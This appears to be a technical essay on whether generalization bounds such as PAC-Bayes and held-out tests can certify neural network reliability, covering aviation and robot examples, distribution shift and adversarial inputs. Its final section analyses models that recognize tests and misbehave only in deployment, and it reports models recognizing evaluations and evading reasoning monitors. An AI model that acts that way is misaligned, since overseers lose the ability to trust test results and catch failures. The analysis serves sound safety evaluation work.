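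The two studies can't be compared directly, because most networks in the earlier one used dropout and none in the later one did. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found that no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than a coin flip on average, whereas the path norm had a τ of 0.934 for depth in the earlier study. But in both studies, the path norm and the PAC-Bayes flatness measures did well on average, and spectral norms did poorly.

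More recently, *Position* (2025) argued that many generalization measures are fragile, meaning that a small change in training can alter them considerably while hardly affecting the network. Its experiments include larger architectures, such as ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The regret that Yang and colleagues studied tracked the generalization gap much more closely, but it is almost a direct measurement of the gap.

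### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that generalization bounds can grow with more training data, when they should shrink. They trained five-layer networks on different amounts of MNIST, updating the weights after every image, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images, while two well-known spectral-norm bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as many images would reduce the test error to about 30% of its earlier value and make the bounds more than six times as large.

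The bounds have √n in the denominator, but the norms in the numerator grew faster. The product of the spectral norms grew about in proportion to n, and the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of images.

### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Zhang and colleagues showed that a bound over everything an architecture can compute is vacuous. Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether any uniform convergence bound could work, and they constructed a problem in which such bounds fail even when they cover only the networks that training finds.

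Each input has a short part and a long part. The short part contains the signal, which points in one direction for the positive class and in the opposite direction for the negative class. The long part contains only Gaussian noise and has many more dimensions than there are training examples. The model is a linear classifier whose weights start at zero. It learns by adding each training input, multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, to the weights.

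Suppose there are 1,000 noise dimensions per training example. With the scaling that Nagarajan and Kolter chose, the output on a new input, multiplied by the correct label, is the sum of two terms:

- The signal contributes 4.
- The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, because the noise in a new input is almost unrelated to the noise in the training inputs.

The classifier therefore misclassifies about 0.004% of new inputs. On a training input, the noise adds about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that input's noise. The total is about 36, so the training error is zero.

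If we reverse the noise in every training input but keep the signal and the labels the same, the total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier gets every one of these inputs wrong. But Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original.

A uniform convergence bound need not hold for a fraction δ of datasets. On each of the rest, it must limit the gap between true error and error on that dataset for every classifier that training could produce from any of them. If δ is 5%, then for at least 90% of datasets, the bound must hold on both the dataset and its reversed version. A classifier trained on such a dataset has a true error of almost zero but an error of 100% on the reversed version, so the bound can't be lower than about 100%, even though the classifier generalizes almost perfectly.

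The same effect appeared in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to distinguish points on two spheres of radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label gives a dataset that is as likely to be drawn as the original, but the trained network misclassified every point in it. This part of the argument relies on an experiment, because nobody has a formula for the trained network.

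The theorem covers only two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training error and true error in both directions. In the example, the error on the reversed data is far above the true error, whereas overfitting means that the training error is below the true error. A one-sided bound over the same classifiers could be close to zero, since nearly all of them have a tiny true error. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this, but reply that existing methods give two-sided bounds and are hard to make one-sided. They also argue that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in these examples. They leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization, such as weight decay.

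Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem shows that uniform convergence fails on certain constructed problems, and they only conjecture that ordinary networks behave similarly. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026) overstate this result in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* when they describe it as a proof that any uniform bound over a fixed set of networks must be vacuous in deep learning.

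They conjecture that SGD finds a decision boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny irregularities near the training data. These irregularities rarely affect new inputs, but they make a uniform bound useless. This could explain why the best bounds apply only to networks with added noise or compressed weights, since both changes may smooth the irregularities away. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few parameters and a good bound.

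### Explaining a simpler substitute

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, responded by applying uniform convergence to a substitute for the trained model. The generalization gap of the original model is the sum of three differences:

- the true error of the original minus the true error of the substitute
- the generalization gap of the substitute
- the training error of the substitute minus the training error of the original

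If the substitute belongs to a simple enough class, uniform convergence bounds its generalization gap, and other arguments can bound the other two differences. In the example with reversed noise, a natural substitute is the classifier without its noise weights.

Negrea and colleagues worked this out for linear regression with more features than examples. The model uses the smallest weights that fit the noisy labels exactly, so its training error is zero, but its true error can't be lower than the variance of the label noise. Under suitable conditions on the features, the true error approaches that minimum. However, for any class likely to contain the trained model, the largest gap between training and true error can't settle at or below 1.5 times the noise variance, so a bound based on uniform convergence alone overstates the model's error. Their substitute is the model that the same procedure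 would learn from labels without noise. Uniform convergence does hold for these substitutes, which leads to a useful bound for the original model.

They also analyze a classification problem modeled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. There, discarding a few bits of information about the training data is enough to produce a substitute for which uniform convergence holds.

This reply shows that uniform convergence can help explain generalization even where it fails alone, but the argument is hard to apply to a real network. Training on noise-free labels requires knowing which labels are wrong, and bounding the difference in true error requires knowing the data distribution. Extending compression bounds from the compressed network to the original raises the same difficulty.

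### Only the networks that training visits

Another reply is to consider only the weights that one training run passes through. According to Leroux and colleagues, almost all the bounds of this kind have the same general form:

largest gap along the run ≲ √((complexity of the path + dependence on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where ≲ means that constants are left out. Researchers measure the complexity of the path by its fractal dimension, by the total length of the shortest tree connecting its points, or by an effective number of separate points. Weights that stay close together make the path simpler.

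The complexity of the path can't fully explain generalization. If the path contains only the final network, it is a single point with no complexity, even if that network has memorized random labels. The second term, which measures how much the visited weights depend on the training data, then has to account for the whole gap between training and test error. Leroux and colleagues write that no usable limit on this term is known for SGD or for Adam, another common optimizer.

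The newest bounds replace this term with an assumption about *stability*, which means that changing a few training examples changes the loss only slightly. These bounds are proportional to the cube root of a stability constant. Even if this constant were as low as 1/n, with n = 55,000 training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, one of the formulas would still add at least 10.5 percentage points before counting the complexity of the path. That formula also limits only the average gap over training sets. The survey does not compute a bound for any network, and whether ordinary training is stable enough is a separate question.

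### A simple problem that PAC-Bayes can't handle

*A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) shows that PAC-Bayes can fail on a very easy problem. The inputs are whole numbers, and a number is labeled positive if it is above some unknown threshold. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for any threshold that agrees with them to have an error below 25% with 99% confidence, however large the numbers are.

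The theorem applies to any learning algorithm, any number of examples and any value K. For each combination, there is a distribution of inputs and a threshold such that, whatever the prior, with probability at least 1/16 either the KL divergence exceeds K or the true error exceeds 25%. The prior may even depend on the true distribution.

The reason is that a good posterior has to switch from negative to positive near the right place, which depends on the examples. If there are enough possible places, no prior can give substantial probability to all of them. The actual proof is harder because it has to cover every algorithm, including those that add noise to hide the exact place.

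The difficult distribution depends on the algorithm, so the order in which the two are chosen matters. If the distribution of inputs is known in advance, one can choose 100 thresholds so that 1% of the inputs fall between each neighboring pair. A uniform prior over these thresholds limits the divergence to ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

For arbitrary algorithms, the theorem also requires astronomically large numbers, which Livni and Moran describe as perhaps the biggest caveat. The number of examples PAC-Bayes needs grows at least like the *iterated logarithm* of the largest input, which is the number of times one has to take a logarithm before the result is at most 1. In base 2, the iterated logarithm of a number with almost 20,000 digits is only 5. For inputs stored in 32 bits, a uniform prior over all possible thresholds gives a divergence of about 22 nats. With 10,000 examples and no training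 mistakes, the PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate is then 0.3%.

According to NeurIPS's *Meta Review* (2020), reviewers also objected that the paper used a loose version of the PAC-Bayes bound and that the one-dimensional problem had little practical interest. The authors replied that a tighter version can fail too, and that the result extends to any class of classifiers that includes thresholds, such as linear classifiers with many inputs. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) uses the theorem to show that a similar limit applies to any class with infinite *Littlestone dimension*. For such a class, an opponent who chooses the examples one at a time can force any learner to make arbitrarily many mistakes.

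Changing what the prior may depend on avoids the problem. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) develops bounds that work for general classes with finite VC dimension. Their prior may depend on the training examples mixed with an equal number of fresh ones, but not on which are which. A threshold can split fifty training examples and fifty fresh ones in at most 101 ways, so a uniform prior over these splits limits the divergence to 4.6 nats, however large the examples' values are.

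### No bound is tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) shows that, for overparameterized models, no bound computed only from the training set and the trained model can be close to the true error for all learning algorithms and all distributions. A model is overparameterized when it can fit far more than the training data determine.

For example, suppose a model can represent every possible labeling of a very large set of images, and a random function determines the true labels. An algorithm that always outputs that function has a true error of zero. If the algorithm instead outputs a function that matches the true labels on the training images and is random on the rest, its true error is about 50%.

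In both cases, someone who sees only the training set and the trained model sees random labels and a random function that fits them. A bound computed from these must therefore give the same range of values in both cases. To be valid in the second case, the bound must usually be at least about 50%, so it is usually about 50 points too high in the first.

In this example, knowing the algorithm would be enough to get a tight bound, since an algorithm that always outputs the same function can't overfit. But the paper also finds a trade-off for bounds that may depend on the algorithm. In the overparameterized setting, if an algorithm does well on certain distributions, no such bound can be tight for it on all distributions.

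These results don't rule out a tight bound for the networks and data that occur in practice. They imply that such a bound must use some assumption or information about those networks and data, and will be loose where that assumption or information doesn't apply. A held-out test set supplies such information directly, because training never used it.

### A soft preference for simplicity

Andrew Gordon Wilson is more optimistic, and argues in a 2025 paper that deep learning isn't so mysterious. His main idea is that a model can be very flexible and still generalize as long as it has a soft preference for simple functions. For example, a high-degree polynomial whose higher powers are penalized more heavily can fit a complicated curve if the data require one, but it will stay close to a straight line if a line fits well. A hard restriction that forbade the higher powers would prevent the model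 from fitting complicated data.

The Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds express the same idea, since they allow every function but penalize those with longer codes or lower prior probability. Wilson argues that this explains why models with more weights than training examples can succeed, and why *benign overfitting* occurs, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly but still predicts well. Both can also occur in simple linear models.

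This is a good answer to the claim that the random-label experiment contradicts existing theory. The computed bounds also support this answer, because they are much lower for true labels than for random ones, and the bounds from Qiu and colleagues fall as language models grow.

A low PAC-Bayes bound shows that the trained network is simple according to the bound's prior, but not that training prefers simple functions. Whoever computes the bound chooses the prior, and the theorem holds whether or not training favors the same functions. The bound also doesn't show how training arrived at that network, or whether a different training method would have done the same. Most of the computed bounds are for compressed or noisy networks, so some of the simplicity may come from the changes made to obtain the bound.

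### Proof and explanation

Dziugaite and colleagues use linear classifiers to show how a valid bound can fail as an explanation. When there are many more examples than input features, the VC dimension can explain why a linear classifier generalizes. If we add features and the classifier still does well, the VC dimension no longer explains it, but a wide margin might. The margin bound can be written in terms of the size of the learned weights, but then doubling all the weights doubles the bound without changing any predictions. The size of the weights therefore can't be why the classifier generalizes, even if the bound happens to match the true error.

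A useful test of an explanation is therefore whether it predicts the effect of a change. The PAC-Bayes and compression bounds predict the effect of replacing true labels with random ones, but they are much less reliable for changes in depth or width. Bounds with a prior learned from data predict such effects more easily, but for the same reason that the error on a test set would.

Data-free bounds provide part of an explanation. They show that a network will perform well on new data if it has a short enough description, or if enough of the prior's probability lies on networks that fit the training data. They don't explain why those conditions hold. Picard-Weibel and colleagues prove that the best possible bound depends only on how training error is distributed under the prior. That leaves open why a prior that ignores the labels gives good networks as much probability as it does, and why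 training finds them. Dziugaite and Roy obtained their KL divergence of 5,144 nats by measuring a network after training it. A full explanation would let us derive a figure of about that size from the images, the architecture and the training method.

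## How rare a failure can a bound rule out?

A bound can be useful without explaining why a network works if it shows that failures are rare enough. But with n independent examples, neither a test set nor a PAC-Bayes bound can certify a failure rate much below 3/n at 95% confidence. Certifying one failure in a million therefore takes at least roughly three million examples, and the one-in-a-billion rates that aviation demands would take about three billion, which is impractical.

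### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. After n trials without a failure, the held-out bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. That gives pn = ln 20, or about 3, so the failure rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is known as the *rule of three*.

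Certifying a failure rate of at most one in a million takes about 3 million failure-free trials at 95% confidence, or 4.6 million at 99%. A single failure in n trials raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to 4.7/n. A network that classified all 10,000 MNIST test images correctly could be certified, at 95% confidence, to have an error rate of at most 0.03%.

A cleverer analysis of the same n trials can't certify a failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A system with a failure rate just under 3/n has a better than 5% chance of passing all n trials, so a method that certified a lower rate after n trials without a failure would be wrong about such a system more than 5% of the time.

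The limit is this low only because there are no failures. Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that the uncertainty in a test result from n trials shrinks like 1/n when the error is almost zero, but only like 1/√n in general. Measuring an error rate of 1% to within one in a million would take about 27 billion trials.

### The same calculation for PAC-Bayes

If the posterior makes no training mistakes, the PAC-Bayes limit is approximately (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. With 55,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of zero, this is 9.1/55,000, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. So even in the best case, the bound guarantees only an error rate of at most about one in 6,000, compared with one in 18,000 for the rule of three. The table shows how many examples are needed to reach lower limits, assuming no mistakes.

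| Certified error rate | Held-out bound | PAC-Bayes, KL = 0 | PAC-Bayes, KL = 5,144 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 690 | 510,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8,200 | 5.2 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 12 million | 5.2 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 15 billion | 5.2 trillion |

The last column uses the divergence of Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network, but it is too optimistic for that network because the stochastic network gets 2.8% of its training images wrong, and no amount of data brings the bound below the training error. With a prior learned from part of the data, the requirement can come close to that for a divergence of zero.

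Estimating a stochastic network's training error from random draws loosens the bound further. Even if none of Dziugaite and Roy's 150,000 draws had made a mistake, their formula would have given an upper limit of about one in 28,000 on the average training error. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take 5.3 million draws, each tested on the whole training set.

### What aviation demands

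For comparison, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying large airplanes, ties the allowed probability of a failure to its severity. The last column of the table applies the rule of three to each probability.

| Severity | Worst effect on people on board | Allowed probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
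| Minor | Discomfort | about 10⁻³ | 3,000 (4 months) |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | about 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | about 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion (342,000 years) |

According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the last figure comes from an overall goal of less than one accident caused by the aircraft's systems in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each can occur at no more than a hundredth of that rate.

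In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most 10⁻⁹. Software that just meets this requirement runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years to appear. By the rule of three, certifying the software with 95% confidence would take about 342 years of testing without a failure.

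They also considered extrapolating from the history of bug fixes. In one experiment, successive fixes lowered a program's failure probability per input from 98% to less than 0.1%. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

If a system makes many decisions an hour, a limit on its failures per hour also requires a much lower failure rate per decision. A network that classifies ten images per second and misclassifies one in a million makes a mistake about every 28 hours. To make only one mistake in a billion hours, it could misclassify only about three images in 10¹⁴.

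Aviation gets around the problem by using evidence that a generalization bound doesn't, about how the system is designed and built. The FAA requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so engineers can calculate the probability that several parts fail together. If two parts fail independently, and each fails once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Testing each part for that failure rate would take about 95,000 hours. But Butler and Finelli object that separately written programs may not fail independently, and that no feasible experiment could show that they do at such low failure rates. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and relies partly on *development assurance*, a disciplined process of specifying, checking and verifying the design.

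### What an average hides

A PAC-Bayes bound limits only the average error over networks drawn from the posterior. If that average is 1%, Markov's inequality still allows 10% of the networks to be wrong on 10% of inputs, or 1% to be wrong on every input.

Whether this matters depends on how often the weights are drawn. If the network draws new weights for each prediction, a user sees a 1% error rate either way. But if a manufacturer draws weights once for each of 1,000 devices, about ten of the devices could fail every time. The bound doesn't rule this out, though real posteriors are probably not this uneven.

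Errors can also be concentrated in certain inputs. A fixed network with an error rate of 1% might misclassify every case of a condition that makes up 1% of the data. Certifying an error rate of at most 1% within a condition takes about 300 examples of it, all classified correctly. If the condition occurs once in 1,000 inputs, collecting those examples takes about 300,000 inputs.

Finally, an error rate counts a harmless slip and a disaster equally, whereas the FAA allows minor failures to be a million times as frequent as catastrophic ones. Bounding the average loss per trial would account for severity, but it wouldn't reduce the number of trials needed to rule out rare disasters. If a slip has a loss of 1 and a disaster a loss of a million, the upper bound on the average loss after n trials without a failure is 3 million divided by n. Lowering that bound to 1, the loss from one slip per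 trial, takes 3 million trials, the same number as certifying directly that disasters happen at most once in a million trials.

### Several kinds of error at once

Adams, Shawe-Taylor and Guedj, in *Controlling Multiple Errors Simultaneously with a PAC-Bayes Bound*, replace the single error rate with a list of rates, one for each type of outcome. For a medical test, the types could be correct answers, missed diseases and false alarms. If q₁, …, q_M are the average training rates of the M types and p₁, …, p_M the true rates, the theorem limits

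q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + … + q_M ln(q_M/p_M).

The limit has the same form as in the ordinary PAC-Bayes theorem, but a larger quantity that depends on M replaces the 2√n. To bound the average loss from mistakes, one finds the list of true rates that satisfies the limit and gives the highest loss. This bound holds for every choice of losses at once, so the certificate remains valid if a hospital later decides that missed diseases are more serious than it had thought.

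Adams and colleagues tested this on two-class versions of MNIST and HAM10000, a set of skin lesion images. They assigned a loss of 1 to one kind of mistake and 3 to the other. With a prior learned from part of the data and 94% confidence, the bounds on average loss were 0.264 for MNIST and 0.838 for HAM10000. The HAM10000 bound is vacuous by the stricter standard, although Adams and colleagues call both bounds far from vacuous because the highest possible loss is 3. Always choosing one class gives an average loss equal to the frequency of the other, and the opposite choice gives three times the remaining frequency. The smaller of these two losses is at most 0.75, whatever the mix of classes.

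A simpler method is to bound each type of error separately and combine the bounds with a union bound. This also covers every weighting of the error types. Adams and colleagues compared the two methods by the share of all combinations of true error rates that each leaves possible. On MNIST, their theorem left 0.25% and the separate bounds left 0.28%, but on HAM10000 the theorem left 0.12% and the separate bounds left 0.11%.

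When there are many types of error, bounding each type separately gives much tighter limits on the rare ones. With ten classes, there are 100 combinations of predicted and true class. Suppose there are 55,000 examples, the divergence is zero, and one kind of mistake never occurs in training. At 95% confidence, the theorem of Adams and colleagues limits that mistake's true rate to about 0.67%, because the term that depends on M is about 366 nats. Separate bounds add only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, to the usual term and give a limit of about 0.025%.

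### Certifying robots

*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applies PAC-Bayes bounds to robots, where a failure can be a collision rather than a wrong label. It bounds how often a robot fails in environments it has not seen before. The posterior is a distribution over *policies*, the rules that turn sensor readings into movements. Each example is a whole environment, such as a field of obstacles or an object to grasp, and the loss is 1 if the robot fails there and 0 if it succeeds.

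A simulated run of 100 time steps therefore counts as one example, not 100. *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation* (2026) also counts each trial as one example, though for a different kind of bound, because successive moments in a trial depend on each other while the trials are independent.

The table shows the results of Majumdar and colleagues, with certificates at 99% confidence.

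| Task | Training environments | Certified success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles, 50 possible policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| | 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Avoiding obstacles, ten adjustable numbers | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Grasping objects with a neural network | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Flying a drone, 100 possible policies | 1,000 | 88.6% | 90% (18 of 20 flights) |

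These certificates are much closer to the measured rates than the MNIST bound was. With only 50 policies and a uniform prior, the divergence can't exceed ln 50, or 3.9 nats. More environments tightened the certificate but hardly improved the robot, which still collided in about one run in twelve. Even if one of the 50 policies had never failed in 1,000 environments, the bound would have certified a success rate of only about 98.7%.

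A held-out bound would again be tighter. Majumdar and colleagues simulated 100,000 new obstacle fields to measure the true success rate. For the policy trained on 1,000 environments, a bound from those runs alone certifies a success rate of about 91.0%, compared with 87.9% from PAC-Bayes. In the grasping experiment, a bound from the 1,000 test objects certifies about 79%, compared with 70.6%. But training on the PAC-Bayes bound did seem to improve the robot's performance. It grasped 82.0% of the test objects, while a network with the same architecture trained only to reduce its training cost grasped 78.0%.

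The drone flights are weak evidence, because with two failures in 20 flights we can be 99% confident only that the success rate is at least about 64%. The 88.6% figure applies to simulated environments, but the flights took place in a real netted area. Majumdar and colleagues also note that a policy without randomness may be preferable where safety is critical, but their theorem covers only the average over policies drawn from the posterior.

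Later work extends these guarantees to other controllers. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) combines a bound on a controller's average cost with guarantees of stability, which roughly means that disturbances don't send the system out of control. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) compares bounds with test results on five simulated robots, including a humanoid. *A PAC-Bayes Approach for Controlling Unknown Linear Discrete-time Systems* (2026) covers systems with linear but unknown equations of motion. In all such work, the guarantee depends on how researchers generated the data, as the review *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) emphasizes.

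Another approach is to certify a monitor that warns when the robot is about to fail. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) uses PAC-Bayes to bound the error of such a monitor. But training and testing a monitor requires failures. Showing that it misses at most 1% of failures takes about 300 failures, and the monitor must catch all of them. Collecting that many takes about 3,300 runs if the robot fails in 9% of them, but 300 million if it fails once in a million runs.

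## Does a bound hold when the inputs change or an adversary picks them?

A bound generally does not hold when the inputs change or an adversary picks them, because held-out and PAC-Bayes bounds limit error only on the distribution that produced the data. Extending them to other inputs requires an assumption about how those inputs differ. If some inputs become twice as common, a weaker bound still holds. But if a model acts differently when it recognizes a test, good test results may be no evidence of how it behaves in use.

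### Where the proof breaks

Maurer's proof requires the average of exp(n · kl(q(h), p(h))) over training sets to be at most 2√n for any fixed classifier h. This holds because p(h), the error rate we want to limit, is also the probability of a mistake on each training example, so p(h) cancels when we take the average.

Suppose the classifier is used on inputs from a different distribution, and call its error rate on them the *deployment error*, p′(h). If we replace p(h) with p′(h) in kl, the terms in the proof no longer cancel, because training mistakes still occur with probability p(h). For 1,000 examples, a true error of 1% and a deployment error of 10%, the average is at least e^71, but the proof needs it to be at most 63. The held-out bound fails for the same reason, since mistakes on the test images also occur with probability p(h), not p′(h).

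### When some inputs become more common

The simplest repair assumes that no input is more than B times as likely in deployment as in the training distribution, and that its correct label stays the same. The deployment error is the total probability of the inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Each of those probabilities grows at most B-fold, so

deployment error ≤ B × true error.

For example, a disease might be three times as common at a new hospital as in the training data. If the sick patients there resemble the sick patients in the training data, and the healthy patients resemble the healthy ones, B is at most 3.

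A looser bound stops being useful at a smaller B. When multiplied by B, the 16.1% limit for the stochastic digit network exceeds the 50% error of guessing once B is above 3.1. The 2.0% held-out limit for the ordinary network stays below 50% until B reaches 25.

Rare inputs are the hardest case. Suppose a classifier fails on every member of a group with a training probability of 10⁻⁴ and on no other input. Its true error is 0.01%, and a test set of 10,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no members of the group. In that case the held-out bound is 0.03%. If the group later makes up 10% of inputs, B is 1,000 and the deployment error is 10%. The repaired bound of 30% is correct, but computing it requires knowing that B is 1,000. Certifying a deployment error of 1% for this B would take about 300,000 test examples without a failure, and a sample of that size would contain about 30 members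 of the group.

If the probabilities of most inputs change little, the bound can use an average instead of the worst case. Let M be the average, over the training distribution, of the squared ratio between an input's new and old probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the deployment error is at most √(M × true error). In the example, M is about 101, and the bound falls from 30% to 17.4%. Neither bound is useful if deployment includes inputs that had no chance of appearing in the training data, because B and M are then infinite.

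### What unlabeled data can't reveal

*Domain adaptation* is the study of learning from one distribution for use on another. Often, researchers have plenty of deployment inputs but no labels for them. Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved the standard bound for this situation. For every classifier h in a class,

deployment error of h ≤ true error of h + D + λ.

D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between how often the two disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on deployment inputs. λ is the lowest sum of true error and deployment error that any one classifier in the class achieves.

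To prove the bound, let g be the classifier that achieves λ. In deployment, h can be wrong only if g is wrong or h and g disagree. Their rate of disagreement in deployment is at most D higher than on the training distribution. On the training distribution, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

Unlabeled inputs are enough to estimate D, but λ depends on the deployment labels. Suppose the deployment images look exactly like the training images, but all the labels in a two-class problem are reversed. D is then zero, but λ is 100% because any classifier that is right about an image before the change is wrong about it afterwards. Unlabeled data can't reveal this, so people who use the bound have to assume that some single classifier works well on both the training and deployment data.

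D is also hard to estimate for large networks. A class of networks that can fit random labels contains two that disagree on every deployment image in the sample but agree on every training image. The estimate of D is then 100%, even if the two distributions are identical.

Pascal Germain and colleagues avoid this worst-case pair with PAC-Bayes bounds that average over the posterior. In a two-class problem, for two networks drawn from the posterior,

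average error = ½ × probability that they disagree + probability that both are wrong.

Unlabeled deployment data are enough to estimate the first term but not the second. If all the networks drawn from the posterior make the same mistakes, they never disagree, even when their error is high.

### An adversary with a limited reach

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error when an adversary can alter every input. The adversary may move an image by any Euclidean distance less than R. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by about 0.036 each.

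The original images are still i.i.d., and we can account for the adversary by using a new loss that is 1 if any allowed change to an image makes the network wrong, and 0 otherwise. The PAC-Bayes theorem applies to any loss between 0 and 1, so it applies to this one. This loss is hard to compute because nobody can try every allowed change to an image.

*Randomized smoothing* solves this problem. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and outputs the class that the network chooses most often. A small change to the image can shift these votes only a little, so a large enough majority guarantees that the answer stays the same. If a fraction p of all noisy copies get the winning class, no change smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the answer, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard Gaussian has probability p. Mustafa and colleagues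 use σ = 0.5, so protection against changes of up to 0.5 requires a majority of 84%, and against changes of up to 1, 97.7%.

Their robust loss counts an image as a mistake if the smoothed network is wrong or its majority is too small. They estimate each majority from 10,000 noisy copies of the image. Without smoothing, random noise in the weights tends to make a network easier to attack, which they prove for a linear classifier.

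The experiments use a network with about 4.8 million weights on MNIST, with a prior from 50% of the training data, and one with about 41 million weights on CIFAR-10, with a prior from 70%. Mustafa and colleagues plot the certified and measured errors against R, and describe the bounds as barely above the error on test images. Training on attacked images made the networks more robust without noticeably widening the generalization gap. With a data-free prior on CIFAR-10, the posterior did no better than guessing.

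The bounds may be somewhat too low. Mustafa and colleagues estimate the stochastic network's training error from 300 draws. The theorem in the main text divides the correction for this estimate by the number of training examples, but the appendix version correctly divides it by the number of draws. For CIFAR-10 and an estimated training error of 30%, the correct formula raises the estimate to 39.0% before the PAC-Bayes penalty, while the main-text formula raises it to only 31.2%.

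*Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives PAC-Bayes certificates for linear regression, a simpler model than a neural network, with and without an adversary. The certificates cover both the standard Bayesian posterior and one designed to resist attacks.

All these guarantees hold only if the attack stays within the assumed limit. Rotating an image slightly can move it much further than R even though a person would barely notice. For a chatbot, it is unclear what distance would separate an ordinary request from a harmful one in disguise. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of release.

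### Models that recognize a test

A model can also create a distribution shift by reacting to a difference between tests and real use. Suppose it classifies each input as a test or as real use, and misbehaves only on inputs it classifies as real use. Let a be the fraction of tests it misclassifies as real use, and r the rate at which it misbehaves on inputs it classifies as real use. Its failure rate in testing is a × r. If it classifies all real use correctly, its failure rate in deployment is r.

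With a = 1% and r = 5%, testers would see one failure per 2,000 tests on average. A run of 3,000 tests would have a 22% chance of showing no failures, and the held-out bound would then be 0.1%, a fiftieth of the real rate. The bound is still correct for tests, but for deployment the 3,000 tests count as only about 30, because the model treats the other 2,970 as tests. This is the B-fold repair with B = 1/a. If the model recognizes every test, a is zero and the tests put no limit on r.

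A PAC-Bayes bound may also fail to distinguish a model that always behaves well from one that behaves well only in tests. If every training example looks like a test, the two models have the same training error. The KL divergence may not separate them either, since a rule that depends on one recognizable feature can have a short description. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive. For example, an image classifier that relies on a mark left by one hospital's scanner passes every test on that hospital's images.

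This is already a practical problem. Nolan (2025) reported in *'I think you're testing me'* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deceptive behavior, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to the publication Transformer, Apollo concluded that the model recognized evaluations so often that its low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

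The problem remained in the next models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Researchers cannot determine *a* from these reports. They can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but the model may recognize tests without writing this down. OpenAI uses the broader term *metagaming* for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario itself, and warns that such reasoning may not remain visible as training continues.

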